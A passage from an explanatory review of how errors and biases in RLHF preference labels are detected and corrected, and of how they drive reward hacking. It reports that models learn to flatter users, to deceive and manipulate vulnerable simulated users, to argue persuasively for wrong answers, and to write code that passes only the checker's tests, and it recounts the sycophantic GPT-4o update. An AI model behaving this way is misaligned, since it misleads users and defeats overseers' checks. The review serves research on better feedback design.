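2. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads a record's conversation and both answers in random order. The program notes the probability the model gives to the answer that the rater chose.
3. The model reads the record again, this time after one neighbor and its label. The program calculates the change, log P(label with the neighbor) − log P(label alone). It does this for all 15 neighbors and averages the results.
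4. The program compares this average with the neighbors' own averages and expresses the difference in standard deviations.
5. The researchers flag the records whose scores are furthest from the dataset's median, about 5% of the total.
6. They pair each flagged record with the neighbor that did most to lower the probability of its label.
7. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads both records and decides whether either label is wrong.

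In an example with invented numbers, the model gives a record's label a probability of 0.40 when the record appears alone. After one neighbor, the probability falls to 0.10, a change of ln(0.10/0.40), or −1.39. After a different neighbor it falls to 0.20, a change of −0.69, and after a third it rises to 0.44, a change of +0.10. Suppose the average change over all 15 neighbors is −0.65. If the averages in this neighborhood have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the record's score is (−0.65 − 0.10)/0.30, or −2.5. The researchers would probably flag the record and pair it with the first neighbor.

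The method also flags very high scores. These mostly belong to labels that the model rated implausible before it received any examples, so almost any example made them seem more plausible. Very low scores belong to labels that seemed ordinary until the model received raters' judgments of similar cases.

The name refers to the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one player contributes, averaged over all the groups the player could join. Fifteen neighbors can form 32,768 groups, so Song and colleagues test each neighbor only on its own. This takes 16 model runs per record, one with each neighbor and one with none. They compared this shortcut with an estimate that used larger groups on 200 HelpSteer2 records. The two rankings of neighbors had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.73 between two halves of the larger estimate, so the shortcut loses little accuracy.

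### Errors in HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF

HelpSteer2 has ratings instead of choices, so Song and colleagues adapted the method. Of the 8,433 answers rated 4 for helpfulness, they flagged 344 that, when shown to the model as examples, made other top-rated answers less likely. They then searched the answers rated 0 or 1 for similar answers to similar prompts, which produced 70 pairs. Gemini judged 18 of these to be real contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 random pairs from unflagged answers. The errors included invented citations, wrong calendar dates and ignored formatting instructions.

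The researchers flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 records in HH-RLHF's training data and paired each with a neighbor. Gemini found a contradiction in 41% of the pairs and identified 3,873 faulty labels, some on the flagged records and some on their neighbors. It judged the flagged record to be mislabeled in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for records picked at random and paired in the same way. By Gemini's judgment, errors were therefore 2.2 times as common among flagged records. Scoring the whole dataset took 9.7 hours on one A100 GPU, and Gemini then judged 8,500 pairs instead of 160,800 records.

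If Gemini is right about the random records, roughly 24,000 of the 160,800 labels are wrong, and the audit found about a sixth of them. The scores ranked a faulty record above a sound one with probability 0.657, compared with 0.5 for chance. A simpler method, which trains a model on the data for a while and looks for the labels it fits worst, did slightly better, at 0.706. It requires about as much computing, but the developer has to start training before finding the errors.

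A wrong label in test data penalizes a model for giving the better answer. The researchers flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set, and Gemini confirmed 191 of them as errors. In one, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The rater chose an answer that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that recommended a bus or a taxi.

Most of the 191 errors are less clear than that. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs, all three models agreed on only 48% of them. Given how often each model found a contradiction, they would have agreed on about 33% by chance. At least two models confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed 38. A benchmark's maintainers could correct those 38 with some confidence, but they should have people check the rest.

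### Small gains from retraining

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the HH-RLHF training data. The table shows reward accuracy, the percentage of pairs for which the trained model's implied score was higher for the preferred answer. The last column covers the test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

| Training data | Pairs | Original test labels | Repaired test labels | 142 reversed test labels |
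|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 160,490 | 68.45 | 69.18 | 69.01 |
| Confirmed errors removed | 156,660 | 68.76 | 69.57 | 71.83 |
| All flagged records removed, without Gemini | 152,146 | 68.79 | 69.71 | 72.54 |
| Confirmed errors reversed, or removed if both labels were faulty | 159,516 | 68.96 | 69.77 | 70.42 |

The best cleaned version gained only 0.5 to 0.6 points on the full test set. It gained 3.5 points (five test pairs) on the reversed labels and 3.1 points (three pairs) on the 97 of those that at least two AI judges had confirmed as errors.

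Chance could explain much of the overall gain. A second training run on the repaired data, using an earlier version of the training software, scored 68.55% on the original test labels, barely above the 68.45% for uncleaned data. The researchers also repeated the last fifth of training five times with repaired data and five times with uncleaned data. On the reversed labels, the runs with repaired data scored 3.6 points higher, and each of them beat every run with uncleaned data. On the full test set, they scored only 0.15 points higher.

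The gain on the reversed labels is also partly circular, since Gemini corrected both the training labels and the test labels. A model that had only learned Gemini's preferences would improve on this test. The overall gain is less open to this objection, because 48 of the 50 additional correct predictions came from test pairs that kept their original human labels.

One would expect a small effect from changing 2.4% of the labels in a dataset where perhaps 15% are wrong. The remaining errors are also spread across many subjects, where correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh them.

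### Votes among reward models

An older approach uses reward models to find labeling errors. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the gap between their scores for the chosen and rejected answers. The average gap was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that, on average, the models scored the rejected answer higher. The paper tested reversing these labels, softening them and adding a margin based on the size of the gap.

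A negative gap doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The paper cites a finding that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, so many of these pairs were probably hard to judge. The reward models were also trained on the labels they were used to check, so they would tend to repeat any bias that most raters shared.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, including HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Only one method raised the average score on all four datasets. It removed a pair when more than half of six publicly available reward models scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. Using GPT-4o as the only judge and removing the pairs whose labels it disagreed with raised the score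 on three datasets but lowered it on HelpSteer2 from 6.51 to 5.66.

For five of the methods, Yeh and Li tried both removing the suspect pairs and reversing their labels. Removal led to a higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs flagged by the six-model vote raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, while reversing their labels lowered it to 3.18. A reward model produced these scores, and it may share preferences with the six used in the vote.

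On the full test set, Song and colleagues got slightly better results by reversing labels than by removing them, but they reversed only labels that Gemini had judged to be wrong. Removing a correct label loses one example, whereas reversing it adds an error. Reversal therefore makes sense only when most of the suspect labels are wrong. Gemini judged the label to be wrong in 32.4% of the records that Song and colleagues' scores flagged, so reversing every flagged label would have created more errors than it fixed.

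### Influence functions and a trusted set

An influence function estimates how much a single training example changes a model's performance on examples that the developer trusts. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to reward models with the formula

influence = −∇L(trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(pair)

Here ∇ℓ(pair) is the gradient of the loss on one training pair, which shows how that loss changes with each of the reward model's parameters. ∇L(trusted) is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that determines how far the parameters move when one pair gets more weight. If the influence is positive, giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set.

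Suppose a reward model has one parameter, a bonus for longer answers. A rater chose the longer of two answers, so the loss on that pair falls as the bonus rises, with a gradient of −0.5. In the trusted set, the concise answers are better, so the loss rises with the bonus, with a gradient of 3. If H is 2, the influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.5), or 0.75. The positive result marks the pair as suspicious. A real reward model has too many parameters to calculate H⁻¹ exactly, so Min and colleagues use an approximation.

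In one experiment, researchers reversed 6.56% of the labels in a sample of HH-RLHF to favor longer answers. Ranking labels by influence put a reversed label above an unchanged one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for simpler statistical methods. When the researchers changed labels to favor flattering answers, the figure was 71%.

The researchers then applied the method to the original data and had people check the 100 most suspicious labels. These checkers considered 47 wrong and 38 correct, and judged the other 15 pairs to be ties. By their judgment, reversing all 100 labels would have fixed 47 but made 38 correct ones wrong. In a random sample of 100, people considered 13 wrong, which is close to Gemini's 14.9% in Song and colleagues' audit, though the two checks used different procedures and different parts of HH-RLHF.

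A trusted set of 50 examples was enough for accurate detection, which is small enough for several people to judge every pair carefully. But the examples have to resemble the training data. With trusted examples from HelpSteer2, the 80% fell to 62%. Preparing 100,000 training pairs took 11 hours, but calculating the influences then took only 92 seconds, so a developer can quickly try several trusted sets. The choice of set determines which labels look wrong. A set in which concise answers win will reveal a bias toward length, but it will also flag raters who had good reasons to prefer a longer answer.

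### Losses that assume some labels are wrong

A developer can also leave every label in place and change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance has reversed each label with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Write L(d) for the ordinary log loss, where d is the chosen answer's lead in score. Their corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) L(d) − ε L(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

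On average, the corrected loss equals the loss the developer would have calculated from error-free labels. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the truly better answer scores 2 points higher. With the right label, the ordinary loss would be 0.127. The corrected loss is −0.123 if the label is right and 2.377 if it is reversed. Since 90% of labels are right, the average is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127.

The formula was designed for DPO but also works for training a reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the reward-model version on movie reviews after reversing 40% of the labels. The resulting policy's average reward was 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary loss and 0.99 for training on clean labels. Label smoothing, an older remedy, reached 0.87. It adds the two terms instead of subtracting one, which is equivalent to replacing every label of 1 with 1 − ε.

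Correcting for wrong labels doesn't recover the information lost to them. According to the paper's theory, if a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as with clean data. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are. The corrected loss for any single label also keeps falling as the gap grows, eventually below zero, so with one label per pair it could lead a model to memorize its training data.

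The method's bigger weakness is that it assumes errors are random. If raters prefer longer answers, their mistakes will tend to favor longer answers, and no single error rate ε describes them. The developer also has to know ε, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by testing several values.

With several labels per pair, the developer can treat contested pairs differently from unanimous ones. Ordinary training on majority votes treats a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote alike. RGPO, the method in which Huang and colleagues estimate each rater's reliability, also gives every pair a weight:

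weight = ½ [tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1]

H is the entropy of the vote after adjusting for the raters' reliability. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split, and λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. If all five raters are equally reliable and λ is 1, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote has a weight of 0.51, so the contested pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one. The length-corrected win rate was 38.3% with the formula above. It was 35.5%, the same as for ordinary DPO, when the weight was simply 1 − H, which nearly ignores a 3–2 vote.

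Most of RGPO's benefit seems to come from its estimates of the true labels. Compared with ordinary DPO, using only the estimated labels raised the Arena-Hard score by 1.7 points, while using only the weights, which reduce the influence of contested pairs, lowered it by 1.2. It therefore isn't clear that the weights help on their own.

### Sincere disagreement treated as error

The main objection to all these methods is that an unusual label may be a sincere judgment. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B, and 80 prefer A, 20 prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. The table shows how each treatment of the labels changes the best-fitting score gap between the answers.

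| Treatment | Gap in favor of A |
|---|---|
| Keep every label | 1.39 |
| Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Corrected loss with ε = 0.1 | 1.95 |
| Count each label for B half as much | 2.08 |
| Corrected loss with ε = 0.2 | No limit |
| Remove or reverse the labels for B | No limit |

With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss treats all 20 votes for B as mistakes. RGPO would label A the true winner and give the pair less weight, so the votes for B would affect only that weight.

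The practical harm of filtering out labels depends on what the developer does next. With a weak KL penalty, the policy would write A almost every time even if the developer kept all the labels. But a developer who wants to predict how much people disagree, or to train separate policies for different types of user, needs the removed labels.

Training results can't show whether a label is an error. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the uncleaned data favored the rater's chosen answer in only 41% of the confirmed contradictions, compared with 71% of clean records. These labels also pulled more often against the direction in which training was moving the model. Both results show that the labels conflict with the rest of the data, but a minority's sincere preferences would conflict with it too.

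To protect such preferences, Song and colleagues instruct Gemini to report a contradiction only if a label is "objectively" wrong, and to ignore toss-ups and pairs in which both answers are poor. This strict standard should keep Gemini from flagging the labels of a rater who simply likes shorter answers. It also explains why the clearest examples of contradictions involve invented sources and dangerous advice.

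But Gemini still has to judge what is objective. Some of the faults it confirmed, such as needless clarifying questions and a condescending tone, are ones reasonable people can disagree about. The three AI judges applied the standard quite differently, finding contradictions in 38%, 35% and 25% of the flagged test pairs. The instructions also rank harmlessness above helpfulness, but some of HH-RLHF's raters were asked only which answer was more helpful. Those raters could have answered correctly and still given labels that Gemini marks as wrong.

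The method has another safeguard, the one-of-a-kind score:

score = 1 − (number of records that list this one as a neighbor) / 15

The researchers keep any record with a score above 0.9, a score that means at most one other record lists it as a neighbor. This rule exempted 2,409 records, or 1.5% of the dataset, from deletion. It makes sense for unusual subjects, where a prompt with no close neighbors may look inconsistent only because the examples are irrelevant to it.

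The score depends only on the prompts, so it protects rare questions but not rare opinions. Suppose many people ask a chatbot how to cope with grief, and a few raters prefer religious answers to secular ones. The score would not protect those raters' labels, because the prompt is common and its neighbors mostly have secular winners. The only remaining safeguard would be for Gemini to recognize the choice as a matter of opinion. The version without Gemini lacks that safeguard, and it deleted almost 5,000 pairs that Gemini had found consistent.

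### A deciding model with the raters' biases

All of these searches depend on labels conflicting with similar records, other reward models or a trusted set. If every rater makes the same mistake, similar records won't contradict one another. For example, if the invented statistics about road reporting had also received a 4, the method would not have paired them with the invented articles.

As with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a bias that most raters share makes the accurate labels look suspicious. Suppose 90 of 100 similar records favor a flattering answer and 10 favor an accurate one. The method may flag those 10. If the deciding model also favors flattery and reverses five of them, the dataset becomes more consistent but less accurate. The split is then 95 to 5, and the fitted gap in favor of flattery rises from 2.2 to 2.9.

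Using several AI judges helps only if they have different biases. On test examples where all three judges had confirmed an error, the models Song and colleagues evaluated disagreed with the human label 87 to 95% of the time, compared with 35 to 39% on the whole test set. This could mean that unanimous verdicts are especially reliable, or that language models trained on similar data share preferences. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility but collected no new human labels that could rule it out.

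A developer can test whether the filter removes opinions as well as mistakes by giving a sample of flagged pairs to new raters from the same population as the original ones. The new raters should answer the same question without seeing the old label or the AI's verdict, and the sample should include pairs whose labels the AI accepted. If the new raters often repeat labels that the AI marked as wrong, the filter is probably removing opinions too. But raters who share the original raters' bias will also repeat their errors, so for factual and safety questions the developer needs people who can check the answer.

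## How feedback design affects reward hacking

Cleaning a dataset removes some of its errors, but the remaining errors can do disproportionate harm, because training against the reward model makes the answers it overrates more common. A flaw that affects one answer in a hundred at the start of training can affect most answers by the end.

How easily a policy can exploit an error depends on where the error came from. Random mistakes, such as slips and guesses, do the least harm. If five raters each independently pick the worse answer 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 5.8% of the time. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out when a reward model learns from many similar pairs.

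A majority vote doesn't remove a bias that raters share. Suppose five raters all like long answers, and this leads them to pick the worse answer on the same 20% of pairs. The majority is then wrong on those pairs too, and adding raters with the same taste wouldn't help. Training can also exploit this bias far more easily than random mistakes, because a longer answer scores higher every time.

Raters make some errors because they can't see the relevant facts. A rater who hasn't read the source can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, and so will favor whichever answer looks better supported.

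Finally, a correct label can contain too little information to show why an answer won, for example whether raters preferred it for its accuracy or its length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, and that more data of the same kind doesn't settle which one is right.

### Overoptimization curves

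Measuring how far a policy has exploited its reward model requires knowing how good its answers really are, and collecting human judgments on that scale is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost by replacing the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. This model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized answers against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

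The smaller model's score kept rising in both cases, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much each step away from the starting model helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for n up to 60,000.

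Training the reward models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

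The labels in this experiment had no errors, because the gold model's preferences defined quality. The smaller models were still exploitable, since they had too little data or too few parameters to reproduce the gold score for every output. Better raters alone therefore can't prevent reward hacking.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent reward hacking either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse.

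### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√min{log M, K}

Once K exceeds log M, letting the policy move further from its starting point brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. The formula also implies that data has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling the data from there adds less than 3%.

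The MIT team tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. They selected the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the peak true quality for each amount of data, M. The proposed formula, a curve in √log M, accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. For the smallest model, a curve in √M accounted for 80% and a straight line for 57%, but a curve in log M did almost as well as the proposed formula.

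The team then added random mistakes to the labels, so that 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's choice. The same formula still accounted for about 95 to 96% of the variation. This means that more labels keep improving the result even when a third of them are wrong, as long as the mistakes are random. But the theory and the experiment both assume that mistakes are independent, and the team neither used human labels nor trained a policy. If raters share a bias, the reward model learns that bias more precisely as labels are added.

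### Removing one bias at a time

Developers have known for years that reward models can favor longer answers, and some now choose their training data to prevent this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math questions to see whether this works. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often.

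None of the five reward models reliably picked the correct answer regardless of length. The oldest usually picked the correct answer when it was padded but did no better than chance when the lengths were similar. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded, apparently because the attempt to remove the bias toward longer answers had created the opposite bias.

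All five models also scored a wrong answer higher than the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained such a phrase. A policy trained against them could raise its score by sounding certain.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length and certainty by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracked each feature and subtracting it. This took little labeled data and didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on a standard benchmark. The same method didn't work well for sycophancy, probably because sycophancy depends on what the user believes and whether the belief is true, which no single direction captures well. The team tested only reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained on the corrected scores would behave.

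Lamparth and colleagues did train policies, and the results are less encouraging. They took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a leading open reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = r(answer) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

With λ = 4, the length penalty takes 12 points off a 300-token answer. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made them more confident, and the policy got fewer trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy. The team repeated every condition with four random seeds.

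The paper calls this reward bias substitution. Once length no longer raises the reward, training favors other features that happen to correlate with a high score. Ordinary tests can't detect this because they score a fixed set of answers that the new policy didn't write. The paper proves that no such test can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. It also reviews 30 published corrections and finds that none reported enough evidence to show that it had worked. It recommends optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward and measuring how length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness change.

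Small gains on reward-model benchmarks may not mean much, because the benchmarks don't contain the answers that a new policy will write.

### When raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is the most studied bias that raters may share. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that preference training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief when the starting model's answers that agree with the user tend to score higher than its answers that correct the user.

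Training amplifies even a small majority preference among raters. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, and the reward model learns this preference exactly. With a KL weight β of 0.1, the best policy agrees 96% of the time. If raters instead prefer correction 60% of the time, it agrees less than 1% of the time.

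With weak optimization, whether agreement becomes more or less common depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, not on the number of comparisons it wins. Suppose one agreeing answer beats nine different corrections by 60–40 but loses to a tenth by 99–1. The log-odds are +0.41 in nine cases and −4.60 in the last, so the average is −0.09 and light training makes agreement slightly rarer. A correction that almost every rater prefers can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

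Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score answers higher when they agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts as n grew, and reduced it on the others. The comparison is somewhat artificial because the researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree.

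The paper also conjectures that if people prefer answers that match their own beliefs, bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person holds the mistaken belief. Having someone else judge the answers should reduce the bias. Nobody has yet tested this by training policies on labels from prompt writers and on labels from other raters.

### What three datasets contain

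Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured this preference in human data in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to rate how far answers agreed with claims in the prompt and to classify each claim under labels such as valid, invalid or contested. The grader's verdict on whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

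The table shows the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable answer was preferred. The last column covers only claims about morals or relationships that the grader considered invalid.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
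| Chatbot Arena | Visitors judging answers to their own prompts | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless, because agreement is right when the user is right. But a reward model may still learn that agreement in general earns a high score. The figure of 23.4 for Chatbot Arena is what we would expect if people dislike being told they are in the wrong, and it fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. It isn't a test of that conjecture, because the three datasets also differ in topics, chatbots and instructions.

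Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training. A developer could also add pairs in which the user is clearly wrong and the better answer corrects them politely. None of these remedies has been tested on a trained policy in this line of work.

### How much of the sycophancy comes from preferences

Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) took three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, and ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every copy. After learning to imitate good answers, but before any preference training, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Across the nine model-benchmark pairs, preference training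 raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others.

These mixed results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theory that training can push either way depending on the labels. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because all three developers had used DPO or a similar method. The measurements may also account for part of the disagreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) criticizes counting how often a model changes its answer under pressure, as one of the three benchmarks does. That count doesn't separate how strongly the user's claim moves the model from how firmly the model held its first answer, and later training mostly changes the firmness.

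A developer who wants to prevent sycophancy also has to examine the answers the model learns to imitate before preference training. Better preference labels could still reverse a sycophantic tendency in the starting model if raters reliably prefer answers that correct the user.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

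The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the honest answer's combined score is 0.4 higher. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.2 higher, and training moves the policy toward flattering answers.

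The tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

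The episode shows that a company can use several kinds of feedback and still train a sycophantic model without noticing. It tells us less about thumbs data in particular, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with and without the thumbs signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

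### Training on users' ratings

A controlled experiment from the year before had produced similar behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating the rest normally.

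Any check that relies on averages can miss this. If 2% of users get manipulative answers, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of those answers. The researchers also tried further safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad examples. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. The users were AI models, so the experiment shows what behavior training can produce when some raters reward manipulation, but not how many real users would reward it.

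The risk of rewarding flattery differs between paid raters and users. Paid raters judge strangers' conversations under written instructions and have little reason to enjoy the flattery. Users know better whether an answer was what they wanted, but they are also the ones being flattered. Their ratings are therefore most useful for judging relevance and tone, and riskiest when a good answer would disappoint them.

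### Answers that raters cannot check

Raters who want to be accurate can still reward the wrong answer when they lack time or information. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks for which they knew the correct result. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

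The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had no suitable human labels for programming, so they based the reward on their observation that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

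People then judged answers to 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage, which they could read, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. The table shows how often they accepted answers overall and how often they accepted wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
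| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and still passed the tests that people thought of. People used the full three minutes on the trained model's answers to questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they weren't making less effort.

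### The failed replication

The experiment behind these results had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The policy saw so little of the passage that GPT-4o estimated 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. Since the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could raise its score only by being persuasive.

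Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer Llama model, gave both models the whole passage and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the older model or smaller details as well as on the missing text.

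The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. In about a third of the programming cases, the prompts were too long for the policy's input. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment gives little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

The corrected experiment may be more useful than the original for designing feedback. Training without the passage taught the policy almost nothing about the questions, while training with it produced a gain of 23 points. Both the policy and the reward model were given the passage, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better-informed reward model. Still, there is little reason to expect a reward model to favor true answers when it can't see the passage needed to check them.

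### Feedback after the consequences

Ratings given as soon as a chatbot answers can't reflect facts that nobody knows yet. A shopper can say immediately whether a recommendation sounded helpful, but learns only later whether the product does what the chatbot promised. Immediate ratings therefore reward the chatbot for making appealing promises, whether or not the product fulfills them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). Their method first simulates what plausibly happens after the conversation, such as the customer buying the product and finding that it lacks a feature. The rater then judges the answer after seeing the simulated outcome. Hindsight feedback reduced deceptive answers in policies trained with reinforcement learning and in those trained with DPO. In a study with human users, policies trained on hindsight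 feedback also helped people reach their goals more often and earned higher satisfaction ratings than those trained on immediate feedback.

The training feedback came from AI models. Shopping suits the method unusually well because the outcome is quick and clear. Medical or career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things have affected the result. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator. If the policy recommends a treatment that doesn't work and the simulator makes the same error, the simulated patient recovers and the bad advice gets a high rating.

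### Exploiting a rubric

Rubrics make some errors harder to exploit, because an AI judge has to check specific points instead of forming a general impression. But errors that the rubric doesn't cover don't affect the score. In the chest-pain example, an answer that recommends an ambulance, asks how long the pain has lasted and also suggests a dangerous dose of a painkiller would get all 15 points, so training would not discourage the dangerous advice.

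The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is an extreme case because its reward amounted to a rubric with two criteria. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the judge's first test. The experiment's reward was a deliberately simple imitation of human checking, and a developer who had the full test set would have used that instead.

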